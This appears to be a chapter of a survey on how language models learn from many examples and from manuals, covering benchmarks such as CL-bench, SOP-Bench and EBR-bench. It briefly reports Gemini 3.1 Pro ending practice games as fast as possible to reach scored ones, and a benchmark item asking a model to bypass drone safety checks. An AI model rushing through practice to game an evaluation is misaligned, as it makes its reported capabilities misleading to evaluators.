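In many-shot prompting, a user gives a model with a large context window hundreds or thousands of worked examples, each pairing a problem with its answer. Linguistics olympiad contestants, by comparison, work from a page or two of translated sentences. The sixty old fault reports in the bottling manual would be a small case of many-shot prompting.

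Adding examples usually raises accuracy, but on many tasks accuracy soon stops improving, and on some it falls. Accuracy can also rise without the model learning the task, because a larger collection is more likely to contain an example similar enough to the question that the model can copy its answer.

### From a hundred examples to thousands

In 2022 a typical context window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 5 to 100 examples depending on their length. *Structured Prompting* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) got round this limit by dividing up to 1,000 examples into groups that each fitted the window. The model processed each group separately, and only the test question could draw on all of them. With *M* groups, the researchers also multiplied the attention weight on the question's own words by *M*, because the model would otherwise have given too much weight to the examples.

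With 116 examples, a model with 13 billion weights correctly classified 81.4% of questions by type. With 1,000, its accuracy rose to 85.1% and depended less on which examples the researchers drew. Extra examples barely changed accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of facts recalled from memory, presumably because knowing one fact rarely helps a model recall another.

Longer windows soon made the grouping unnecessary. Agarwal and colleagues named the method in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of Google's Gemini 1.5. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Gemini study found gains over short prompts both in classification and in tasks where the model writes a longer answer. Bertsch's group used up to 3,000 examples in their own tests. Most were about 25 tokens long, so a million-token window would hold about 40,000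 of them.

### Curves that rise, level off or fall

Bertsch and colleagues mostly tested small open models, including a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 adapted to read 80,000 tokens. One of their five classification datasets, Banking-77, contains customers' messages to a bank, sorted into 77 categories such as "top up failed". Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised this Llama 2 model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across the five datasets. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since ten examples can't illustrate 77 categories.

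The researchers gave two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, between 50 and 3,000 examples of a similar task with 151 categories. Accuracy soon stopped rising. With more examples, though, the models kept giving fewer answers outside the permitted list, so the examples were partly teaching them the category names.

Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, found all three kinds of curve in small open models. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B, as percentages of answers that exactly matched the expected one:

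| Task | No examples | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence acceptable English?) | 16.9 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 20.3 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 45.6 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 58.1 | out of memory |
| MathQA (multiple-choice maths) | 1.2 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 23.2 | out of memory |

Each question in CoLA and QNLI has only two possible answers, so guessing should get about half the questions right. Scores of 17% and 20% mean the model often answered in the wrong form. The first eight examples probably did little more than correct the form, which is task recognition at most.

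The drops are harder to explain. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. That could be noise, because each score on the standard 500-question test has a sampling error of about two points. The drop on MathQA, from 48% to 23%, is far too large to be noise. Ou and colleagues suggest that too many examples exceed what the model can take in or add irrelevant material, but they didn't test either explanation. An evaluator who tries only one number of examples could underestimate a model by choosing too few or too many.

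### Tables of numbers

Language models are especially bad at learning from plain numbers. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models tables in which each row listed one case's measurements and its category, and asked them to predict the category of new rows. They removed the column names so that a model couldn't use what it already knew about, say, bank loans.

They compared the models with two standard programs. Nearest neighbours finds the eight known rows most similar to the new one and lets them vote. A random forest builds many small decision trees from the known rows and combines their predictions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

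| Learner | 8 rows | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 51.8 | 55.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.8 | 60.2 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.3 | 63.4 | 68.1 | 71.1 |
| Random forest | 59.1 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after further training | 58.4 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 75.3 |

On some datasets, the language models learned nothing from extra rows, which is not visible in the averages. On Vehicle, Qwen as released scored 32.9% with 32 rows and 32.4% with 512, while the random forest rose from 60.0% to 74.7%. On Waveform, GPT-5 mini fell from 44.2% to 32.4%, while the forest rose from 72.7% to 82.7%. The forest's gains show that the extra rows contained useful information, which the language models failed to use.

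Dong and colleagues then trained Qwen further on about three million artificial tasks. For each task, software generated a random network of causes and effects and used it to produce rows of data. Up to 1,024 rows served as examples, and the model had to classify others. The first stage of training used only rows that a random forest had classified correctly. Later training dropped this filter.

This training included none of the test datasets, so the model still had to learn each one from the rows in its context. Its score on Vehicle now rose from 62.9% to 72.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed (73.2%, against 73.8% before). Training had made it better at learning from examples in general, much as a wider prior would in the Bayesian account. However, it did poorly on tasks with more than ten categories, the most it had seen in training, and on forecasting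 exchange rates.

Even if a model scores low here, an agent that can run code can still fit a random forest to the same table.

### Choosing and ordering the examples

With only a few examples, the choice of examples can matter a great deal. Bertsch and colleagues used a simple search program to find the examples that shared the most words with each test question. On Banking-77, choosing one example this way instead of at random raised the score by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, the gain was 4.9 points.

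The order of examples also matters less in long prompts. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many answers as shuffling ten. But with 1,169 examples of the 151-category task, grouping the examples by category cut accuracy by 25.7 points. Anyone who pastes in a file of past cases sorted by category could lose much of its value.

Choosing examples separately for each question is expensive. If the examples stay the same, software can process them once, store the keys and values that attention needs, and reuse them for every question. New examples have to go through the model again. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, estimate the work from the number of pairs of tokens that attention compares. Processing *n* tokens from scratch takes about *n*² comparisons. Adding *t* new tokens to *c* stored ones takes about

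$$ct + t^2$$

Processing a prompt with 200 examples of 100 tokens each and a 100-token question from scratch takes about 404 million comparisons between tokens. Processing and storing all the examples beforehand reduces that to about 2 million. Golchin and colleagues propose a compromise that selects 20 examples for their similarity to the question and keeps the rest fixed and stored. This takes about 42 million comparisons, roughly a tenth of the number needed from scratch. In tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 examples, the compromise beat random selection and did at least as well as the best of the other methods.

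Ou and colleagues vary the number of examples as well. Their program ranks the examples by relevance, adds them in batches, and asks the model after each batch whether it is confident enough to answer. It then computes the entropy of the reply, a measure of how undecided the model is between "yes" and "no":

$$H = -p_{\text{yes}}\log p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}\log p_{\text{no}}$$

The program stops when *H* is low enough. A model that is 95% sure it can't answer has the same entropy as one that is 95% sure it can, so the rule treats both cases the same. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.5% on QNLI and 52.4% on MathQA with this method, better than with any fixed number of examples in the table. The ranking may explain much of the improvement, since the fixed prompts didn't put the most relevant examples first.

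### A near match or a learned task

Nearest neighbours gained 16 points between 8 and 512 rows without inferring any rule. It improved only because a larger collection is more likely to include a similar case. If each example has a 1% chance of being a close match for the question, the chance of having at least one among *n* examples is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

That comes to about 10% with ten examples, 63% with a hundred and 99% with five hundred. A model that only copied the closest example would produce a curve that climbs steeply and then levels off, as many of the measured curves do.

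Bertsch and colleagues tried to separate copying from learning by limiting which examples could attend to each other. Normally, each example's vectors take in information from every earlier example, which might let the model form a representation of the whole task. They divided the examples into blocks and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The test question could still attend to everything.

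On Banking-77, when each example could attend only to others in its own block, blocks of 50 examples recovered 95% of the accuracy of ordinary attention. With blocks smaller than ten, accuracy fell almost to zero. Once the blocks were big enough, adding more of them raised accuracy greatly, even though each example still attended to no more of the others than before. The researchers concluded that long prompts help mainly because the model can find more relevant examples, and much less because it works out better boundaries between the categories.

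Their conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't settle it. With blocks of 50, an example could still attend to as many as 199 others, and information could travel further by passing from block to block through the model's layers. Learning also doesn't require the examples to attend to each other. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the new input attends to each pair separately, so blocking attention between examples would not affect that kind of learning.

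Sorting examples by category hurts performance, which is also evidence against pure copying, because a program that only looked for the closest example would find it anywhere in the prompt. On RingNorm, one of Dong and colleagues' datasets, nearest neighbours reached 58.6% with 512 rows, while the further-trained Qwen reached 93.2% with only 32. Qwen must have picked up something that similarity between rows doesn't capture, although it had first been trained on millions of artificial tables.

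How well a model copes with a long prompt may depend on whether the task requires only a few similar examples or all of them. Ou and colleagues describe a study by Zou and colleagues (2025) that separated these two kinds of task. Models handled prompts of 64,000 tokens on the first kind, but some were already getting worse at 16,000 tokens on the second. In the bottling manual, a new fault report might need only one good match among the sixty old ones, while working out an unwritten rule that runs through all sixty would be the harder kind of task.

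### Reading and fine-tuning on the same material

Bertsch and colleagues compared prompting Llama 2 with worked examples to fine-tuning it on them. When examples were scarce, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Full fine-tuning did best on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the context. On the 151-category task, neither kind of fine-tuning ever beat prompting with the same number of examples. The researchers also cite Mosbach and colleagues (2023), who found that with 16 examples, fine-tuning generally beat prompting on OPT, an older family of models.

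Fine-tuning costs more upfront than putting examples in the prompt, but less per question afterwards. A company with many questions to answer might therefore reasonably fine-tune on 4,000 examples, even if a prompt with 1,000 were just as accurate.

These comparisons test models on new cases of the same kind as the examples. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) instead tests which approach lets a model draw conclusions that its material doesn't state. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its context or through fine-tuning.

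One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". After fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name first, the model had to pick which of four names matched a description, and it got almost none right. When it was given all the sentences in its context instead, it got nearly all of them right. The fine-tuned score somewhat exaggerates the gap, because random guessing would have got a quarter right. The model did worse than that because fine-tuning had taught it to prefer names it had seen as answers, whatever the question.

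Reading the facts in context had a smaller lead over fine-tuning on a richer set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, all renamed with nonsense words. Reading helped with reversed statements and with conclusions that combined two facts, but it helped very little when the text gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest. Reading was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the model had only one in eight documents in its context, while fine-tuning used them all. A smaller version of the model, however, did worse by reading than by fine-tuning on some questions.

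The researchers then combined the two approaches. They had the model read the material in context and write out what followed from it, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data often worked better than putting the original material in context. The conclusions already followed from the original material, but the model hadn't been able to use them after fine-tuning on that material alone.

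Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a procedure, which is closer to what a technical manual teaches. They invented "derivatoids", a way of transforming formulas that resembles differentiation but follows different rules. For instance, 3*x*⁴ becomes 7*x*⁶, because the rule adds the exponent to the coefficient and then adds two to the exponent. Sin *x* becomes meep(*x*), and 35^*x* becomes *x*^35. To transform a product, the model has to write the two parts in reverse order and add the product of their derivatoids:

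$$35^{x} \times \sin x \;\rightarrow\; \sin x \times 35^{x} + x^{35} \times \text{meep}(x)$$

The model saw only solved examples and had to apply the rules to combinations of functions that the examples didn't include. With few examples, putting them in context worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples hardly changed the in-context results but kept improving the fine-tuned ones. The model did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, which suggests it learned a rule rather than copying a case. But the score measured overlap with the correct formula, so it doesn't show how often the model carried out the whole procedure correctly. An answer with the right layout and a wrong exponent would still get most of the credit.

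### Training a document into a model

Most documents aren't collections of solved cases, and fine-tuning a model to predict a manual's text doesn't teach it to use the manual. *Cartridges* demonstrates this with a small trained memory that stands in for a document. A large model's stored keys and values for a 128,000-token text can take up 84 gigabytes, so the researchers froze the model's weights and trained a much smaller set of keys and values instead. When they trained this memory to predict the document's own words, it reproduced the text almost perfectly but answered other kinds of question about it poorly.

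Their solution was to have the model generate questions and answers about the document, one piece at a time. The researchers then trained the memory so that the model gave the same probabilities for each next word without the text as it had with it. Across three benchmarks, the model performed as well with the trained memory as with the full text in context, while using about a thirty-ninth of the computer memory. Training took around half an hour on eight high-end chips for a model with 8 billion weights.

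On the Kalamang-to-English translation test, the trained memory covered the whole grammar book and scored 11.0 chrF points higher than a prompt with the book's first 130,000 tokens, which was about a quarter of the book and all the prompt could hold. The two approaches did equally well when the prompt contained the shorter, hand-picked extract instead. The memory's advantage therefore came from fitting in more of the book, and a model with a million-token window wouldn't need the memory to do that.

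*SIEVE* changes the weights themselves and starts from written instructions plus three sample questions. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the instructions into separate rules or facts.
2. It invents questions that would call for some of them.
3. It answers each question with only the relevant rules in its context.
4. The researchers train the model to give the same answers with no rules in its context.

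In the researchers' main test, the model had to calculate the final price of a shopping basket using 30 discount rules, such as 15% off for senior citizens who spend at least $50. After training on 8,000 invented questions, Qwen3-8B got 36% right without seeing the rules. When the researchers left all 30 rules in context during step 3, the trained model got 30%. The trained model's best accuracy was 37.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of the same model reading the rules at test time. However, they had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and a model that works through the discounts one by one might apply them much better.

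The Kalamang results are less impressive. Without any materials, Qwen3-8B scored 15.9 chrF translating into English. It scored 19.1 with a memory trained by the *Cartridges* method and 24.5 with *SIEVE*. The *SIEVE* paper reports in one place that its method matches plain prompting and in another that both trained versions fall short of it. Its score for *Cartridges* also needs caution, because the *Cartridges* paper reports scores of about 32 to 33 in its own tests, which used different models.

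Both methods train the model on answers it gave with the document in context, so they depend on how well it can use the document there. Llama 3.1 8B got only 4.5% of the shop prices right with the rules in context, and 3.4% after training. For a safety evaluator, testing a model with a document in context is therefore a reasonable first check on what someone could train into it from that document. A model can still do better after training than it did on this test, as Qwen3-8B did on the discounts.

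## Tests on manuals and rulebooks written by experts

At work, people mostly consult manuals, regulations and product documentation, which mix facts, rules and procedures as the bottling manual does. CL-bench, published by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University in February 2026, tests how well models learn from such material. The best of ten models solved 23.7% of the tasks. That figure probably understates the models' ability, because an answer that meets fifteen of sixteen requirements scores the same as one that meets none.

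### Five hundred unfamiliar documents

For CL-bench, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had specialists prepare 500 contexts and write 1,899 tasks based on them. One context describes the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others include product manuals, the rules of made-up games, and measurements of electrons spiralling through a magnetic field. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours of expert work. The input averages 10,400 tokens, or about 26 pages, and never exceeds 65,000 tokens.

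The specialists made the content new to the models in three ways. They invented some of it. They altered real material, for example by changing a historical event or a mathematical definition. They also used sources too recent or obscure to appear much in training data, such as manuals for newly released products. The altered material is especially useful because a model that relies on its training will get it wrong. However, Dou and colleagues don't report separate scores for it.

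CL-bench also reports a closed-book check, in which GPT-5.1 attempted 1,000 of the tasks without the context and solved only 0.9%. Epoch AI therefore describes CL-bench as a measure of learning from context rather than recall of memorised facts. The check shows that models can't produce whole answers from memory, but like any closed-book comparison, it can't show whether a model given the context learns from it or only looks things up in it. Strict scoring also pushes the closed-book result towards zero, since a model that knew half of what a task required would still fail it.

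When given the context, the ten models solved 17.2% of tasks on average. GPT-5.1 came first, Claude Opus 4.5 second with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 last with 13.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, well below GPT-5.1, the model it replaced. In the table, a rubric is one yes-or-no condition that an answer must meet.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Rubrics per task | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
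| Reasoning with specialist knowledge | 663 | 16.7 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Applying a system of rules | 566 | 14.6 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Carrying out a procedure | 471 | 20.1 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Finding laws in data, or working in a simulated world | 199 | 13.7 | 18.1% | 11.8% |

On average, the models did best on procedural tasks, even though those had the most rubrics to satisfy. This is some evidence against the idea that models can use a manual's facts but not its procedures. However, the tasks only require a written answer, such as a plan, a fault diagnosis or a piece of code. The model doesn't have to perform the steps itself, such as running ten empty bottles through a machine, and respond to what happens.

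Dou and colleagues conclude that models are worse at discovering a law in data than at applying a stated one, but their breakdown of the results does not fit this well. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the discovery tasks based on experimental data, more than its average for the whole test. The low overall score on discovery tasks comes from those based on observational records, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and those based on simulated environments, where most models scored below 11%.

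The form of the document made a large difference even within one field. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Models did much worse on tasks that called for legal advice, where Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower. Giving advice requires working out which facts matter and who is involved before finding the right provision. Pei and colleagues similarly found that models used grammar rules better once an expert had analysed the sentence for them.

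No people took the test. The specialists who wrote the material already knew the answers, and outsiders might lack the background to follow it. Without human scores, the 23.7% figure is hard to interpret, because a careful professional might also miss one requirement in sixteen.

### Ignoring a document and misapplying it

One CL-bench context is the software documentation for a drone-delivery system called SkyNet Logistics. The model has to turn operators' requests into code using only documented functions. It must refuse unsafe requests and offer alternatives that follow the rules. One operator asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with `force_launch_override()`, a function that isn't in the documentation.

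Gemini 3 Pro identified this and refused to use the function. Its alternative omitted `Safety_request_airspace()`, which the documentation requires for legal compliance, even though the model's explanation mentioned a related error code. It also did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The answer failed because it met only two of the four rubrics.

Gemini correctly handled the part that the operator's request drew attention to, but it missed a requirement that nobody had mentioned. It could have found that requirement only by checking what the documentation requires for every flight. A text search can't identify a function that a user has forgotten, though it can confirm that a function doesn't exist.

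The researchers sorted failed answers by type of error. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a follow-up that uses everyday records such as group chats, explains the two main types. A model ignores the context if it leaves a relevant fact or constraint entirely unused, and misuses the context if it uses the material but misreads it or combines it wrongly. One answer can contain both errors, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

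| Model and test | Ignored context | Misused context | Wrong format | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, CL-bench | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, CL-bench | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, CL-bench Life | 39.1% | 83.1% | 15.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4, CL-bench Life | 36.0% | 79.7% | 13.2% | 1.5% |

On CL-bench, the stronger models tended to ignore the context less, but all ten misused it in 60 to 66% of their failures. DeepSeek V3.2, which was tested on both benchmarks, left things out more often with professional documents and misread more often with everyday records. This may be because a manual contains many separate requirements that a model can miss, while a chat log requires more interpretation.

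The two errors also need different remedies. A checklist or an instruction to reread the manual might be enough to catch an omission. A misapplied rule is harder to catch, because whoever checks the answer has to understand the rule. If a model often omits steps, evaluators may be underestimating what it can do, since a better prompt might recover the missing steps.

### One missed rubric fails the task

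CL-bench has 31,607 rubrics, an average of 16.6 per task and as many as 114 for a single one. GPT-5.1 acts as the judge and checks each answer against them. A task counts as solved only if the answer passes every rubric. If a model has the same chance *p* of passing each of *n* rubrics, and the rubrics are independent, then

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,n}$$

With *p* at 0.92 and *n* at 16.6, this gives about 25%, so a model could meet 92% of the requirements and score roughly what GPT-5.1 did. The formula also suggests that GPT-5.1's lead on procedures is larger than it looks. To score 23.8% with 20.1 rubrics per task, it would have to pass 93% of them, while to score 18.1% with 13.7 rubrics, it would have to pass only 88%.

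Real rubrics are far from independent. In *PEEK*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several agents (models that work in steps, using tools and seeing the results) on CL-bench and reported both the share of rubrics passed and the share of tasks solved. These agents kept the document outside the model's context and queried it. Some also kept a short map of what the document contained and where, which they built up while working on earlier tasks.

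| Agent | Tasks solved | Rubrics passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 2% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 14% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, with map | 26% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.5, with map | 38% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 mini in OpenAI's Codex software | 30% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5 mini in Codex, with map | 34% | 76.5% |

If failures were independent, an agent that passed 63.4% of rubrics would solve about one task in 2,000. GPT-5 mini with a map solved 26%. Its failures must therefore cluster in some tasks and leave others untouched. If every task counts equally in the rubric figure, the agent passed about half the rubrics on the tasks it failed:

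$$\frac{63.4 - 26}{100 - 26} \approx 0.51$$

Clustering has several likely causes. One early mistake can make a model fail every rubric that depends on it, as when it misreads a contract and then gets five later calculations wrong. Some documents are also easier than others, and a task with three rubrics is easier to complete than one with thirty.

The table also shows that neither number predicts the other well. Qwen3-Coder-Next passed almost half the rubrics but solved almost none of the tasks. GPT-5.5 with a map solved more tasks than GPT-5 mini did in Codex, yet passed fewer rubrics. The solving rates are imprecise, however. They are all even percentages, which suggests a sample of about 50 tasks, and with that many tasks a score of 26% has a standard error of about six points. The map appeared to raise GPT-5 mini's score from 14% to 26%, but that would be a difference of only six tasks.

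The judge also adds some uncertainty. Dou and colleagues had people check 100 of its assessments and found that more than 90% were accurate. On CL-bench Life, pairs of judge models agreed at least 93% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when most answers clearly fail. If two judges each passed 14 answers in 100 and disagreed on seven, each would fail about a quarter of the answers the other passed.

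### When most of an answer is right

GPT-5.4 passed 19% of the tasks in CL-bench Life when it had to meet every rubric. It would pass about 77% if a pass required only 60% of the rubrics. In one task, the user supplied four months of bank statements and asked for the largest recurring drain on their money. GPT-5.4 correctly named convenience stores, but it got the monthly totals wrong and misclassified the cash withdrawals. Someone could use that answer to decide what to cut back on, but not to fill in a budget.

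Partial success is most useful to people who can find and fix the mistakes. An experienced drone operator reading Gemini's code would probably notice the missing airspace request and add it in a minute, but a newcomer might not notice. Rubrics also differ in importance. A human reader can often ignore a wrong format, which affected 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers on CL-bench, but one missing safety step can make an otherwise correct procedure useless.

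How much a user gains from trying again also depends on whether they can recognise a correct answer. The researchers gave five models repeated attempts at 50 tasks from CL-bench Life. With more attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed kept rising, though much more slowly after the eighth, while the chance that all of them would succeed fell steeply. Extra attempts therefore help a user who can pick out the correct answer, but they leave anyone else with several conflicting answers and no way to choose.

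A solving rate of 24% is therefore weak support for an inability argument. An evaluator would need to know which steps the model got wrong and whether the people of concern could correct them. Experts can correct the most errors but need the model least, so it may matter more to people with enough training to spot a faulty step but not enough to write the procedure themselves. A benchmark without human participants can't measure how much the model helps them.

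### Newer models, everyday records and images

The newsletter The Aggregate Digest (2026) reported that by late May 2026 GPT-5.4 led CL-bench with 27.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was eighth of 36 entries with 20.8%. GPT-6 Astra and other models released since then probably do better. Gu and colleagues reported a higher score, 38% for GPT-5.5, but they tested an agent with a map, apparently on a small part of the benchmark.

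CL-bench Life has 405 tasks, each with its own context, and 5,348 rubrics. In one context, a book club plans a dinner over a long group chat in which the date and venue keep changing, and the model must work out what the members finally agreed. Ten models solved 13.8% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.4 solved the most, at 19.3%, but solved 1.7% without the context. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 9.5%, compared with 13.2% on the original test, although tasks in CL-bench Life have fewer rubrics on average.

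The hardest records were personal logs of exercise, health or study, where no model solved more than 10.4% of the tasks. In one task, the model has to compare workouts before and after an injury and distinguish recovery from a plateau, and no single entry contains the answer. In group conversations, the models' most common error was confusing people's roles. Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed that the person who had set up a work channel was the senior member of the team, when a colleague was making the final decisions. Much of an organisation's working knowledge exists only in such conversations and logs, so a model that reads manuals well may still learn little from the organisation's files.

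By May 2026, GPT-5.5 led CL-bench Life with 22.2%. Gu and colleagues present that leaderboard as the original CL-bench's. They use it to argue that GPT-5 mini with a map can compete with much larger models. The leaderboard's categories and scores are those of CL-bench Life, so the comparison doesn't support their claim.

*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to images. Its 3,443 items are divided into three levels. At the lowest level, a model only has to find and combine evidence, for instance to plan a route on a subway map. At the middle level, it applies a method it already knows to new information. In one task, it calculates a company's return on equity from a financial report by multiplying the profit margin, asset turnover and equity multiplier. At the highest level, the model must learn something new, such as the conclusion supported by the evidence in a recent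 medical paper.

The best of six models scored 0.2847 overall. InternVL3.5-30B-A3B did best at the lowest and highest levels and Qwen3.5-Plus did best at the middle level, so skill at using new information doesn't guarantee skill at learning new rules. The overall score is a weak measure of learning from documents, because only 677 items belong wholly to the highest level. It also combines several scoring methods and isn't comparable with the solving rates on CL-bench.

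### Longer documents and longer reasoning

On CL-bench, most models solved roughly 25 to 35% of tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens, and 5 to 10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2%. The drop resembles GPT-5's decline on larger formal grammars, but length may not be the only cause, because the most difficult category also has the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens compared with 8,300 for specialist knowledge.

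On CL-bench Life, several models solved a smaller share of tasks as contexts got longer when they answered directly, but showed no consistent decline when they reasoned first. GPT-5.4 did best on contexts over 32,000 tokens, solving 23.1% of the tasks. The mix of material may explain this result too. Contexts in two of the three categories reach only about 35,000 tokens, so nearly all the longest ones must be activity records. These include game logs, and GPT-5.4 solved 30.4% of the tasks based on game logs.

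Extra reasoning usually helped a little on CL-bench. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%. Kimi K2 gained 5.7 points, while GPT-5.2 gained little and did worse on some kinds of task. For several models, the benefit was larger on long contexts than on short ones.

A model can make errors with a long document because it fails to find the right passage, or because it finds the passage but misuses it. The high rates of misused context suggest that the second problem is common. In Gu and colleagues' tests, adding passages that resembled the question to GPT-5 mini's prompt also helped little. The model still solved 14% of the tasks, and the share of rubrics it passed rose only from 54.5% to 55.6%. But the search may have picked the wrong passages, since a question about launching a drone might not resemble the paragraph on airspace.

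Keeping the full record of its work on earlier tasks about the same document didn't help the agent either. It processed nine times as many input tokens and solved 12% of the tasks instead of 14%. The difference is probably a single task, so the extra text may not have done any harm.

Wei and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that models use evidence less effectively when it is in the middle of a long input. A warning in a manual could therefore have less effect on page 250 than on page 1, even though the model has processed both pages.

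*Recursive Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that long inputs are themselves part of the problem. Its method stores the text outside the model's context and lets the model write code to open parts of it and pass them to further model calls, so no single call has to read everything. GPT-5 on its own lost accuracy faster as texts grew, and the method always did better beyond about 16,000 tokens, which is far less text than GPT-5 can hold. But some of the method's advantage may come from running code and making many calls.

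A cleaner experiment would give a model only the relevant pages, then the same pages inside the full manual, and ask it to quote the rule before applying it. If the model quoted the rule correctly both times but applied it worse with the full manual, failing to find the rule could not explain the difference.

### Operating procedures in industry

Companies write standard operating procedures so that staff do a job the same way every time. In *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could follow such procedures using software tools. The 1,811 tasks cover ten kinds of work, including classifying dangerous goods, inspecting aircraft and registering patients. The agent has to call the right tools in the right order, follow the branches that apply, and reach the correct outcome.

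Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the procedures in SOP-Bench, and human experts checked them. The researchers then made some messier by adding irrelevant background, outdated alternatives and tools that duplicated one another. Because a model wrote the drafts, the procedures may resemble text that models already know. Tasks such as registering a patient are also familiar, so SOP-Bench tests whether an agent can follow a document more than whether it can learn something new from one.

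The researchers tested agents that only called tools, which succeeded on 27% of tasks on average, and agents that alternated written reasoning with actions, which succeeded on 48%. These results date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. When agents had far more tools than they needed, they called a wrong one nearly every time.

The procedures average only about 1,300 tokens, or three pages, so length can't explain most of these failures. Nandi and colleagues point instead to what the procedures leave out. For example, a real patient-registration procedure from a Texas health centre requires staff to verify insurance in two separate steps, without explaining how to do it or why it is done twice. An agent has to guess what an experienced clerk would already know.

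## Agents given rulebooks, strategy guides and their own notes

A clerk learns how to check a patient's insurance by registering many patients, and an agent can also learn from its attempts. Unlike a model writing an answer for CL-bench, it sees the result of each step, and it can write notes for its next attempt.

Working for hours also fills the context window, because every action and result adds text. When the window is full, the software around the model, called its harness, replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a step known as compaction. Suppose an agent running the bottling line discovers that caps come loose when the guide rail sits too high. If neither the summary nor its notes include this, the agent will have to discover it again.

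In July 2026, the leading agents seemed unable to improve at a complicated board game by playing it, even when they had the rulebook. By October, some of them could. Between those months, advice from human experts helped agents, though by very different amounts.

### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the research group Epoch AI describes a test it built around the game Earthborne Rangers. A player explores a wilderness, overcomes obstacles and pursues objectives. The game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it. It also consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision can't explain a low score.

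One playthrough covers the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours. The agent has to discover the playthrough's 21 objectives, which include completing missions and unlocking rewards. Its prompt contains a shortened rulebook, and the agent can also open the full rulebook and a glossary, look up cards, consult the map and keep a folder of notes.

In the standard run, an agent plays the game ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and its score is the better of the last two. For most models, the context is compacted whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times per playthrough. By the tenth playthrough, the agent's only record of the first is what remains in its notes and summaries.

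### Flat scores in July

Epoch AI published its first results on 1 July 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human reached. They outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The models' main weakness was managing fatigue, a mechanic that removes cards from the player's deck when a creature or obstacle hinders the player. The day ends when the deck is empty. An expert deals with threats using few resources before pursuing objectives, and takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, compared with 3.5 for random play and 2.1 for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

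Epoch also reports how many rounds a day lasts at each of these rates. The figures fit a simple formula in which a 24-card deck loses one card per round in ordinary play and *f* more to fatigue:

$$\text{rounds per day} = \frac{24}{1 + f}$$

That gives 15 rounds for the expert, 7.7 for the two models and 5.3 for random play. The models' fatigue was about halfway between that of random play and expert play, but they gained only a quarter of the expert's extra rounds over random play. The agents had the fatigue rules in their context but did not act on them every round when an objective was within reach.

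The agents also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 types of deck even by a coarse count, yet agents used their most common type in at least half of their practice games. In some runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the games that counted.

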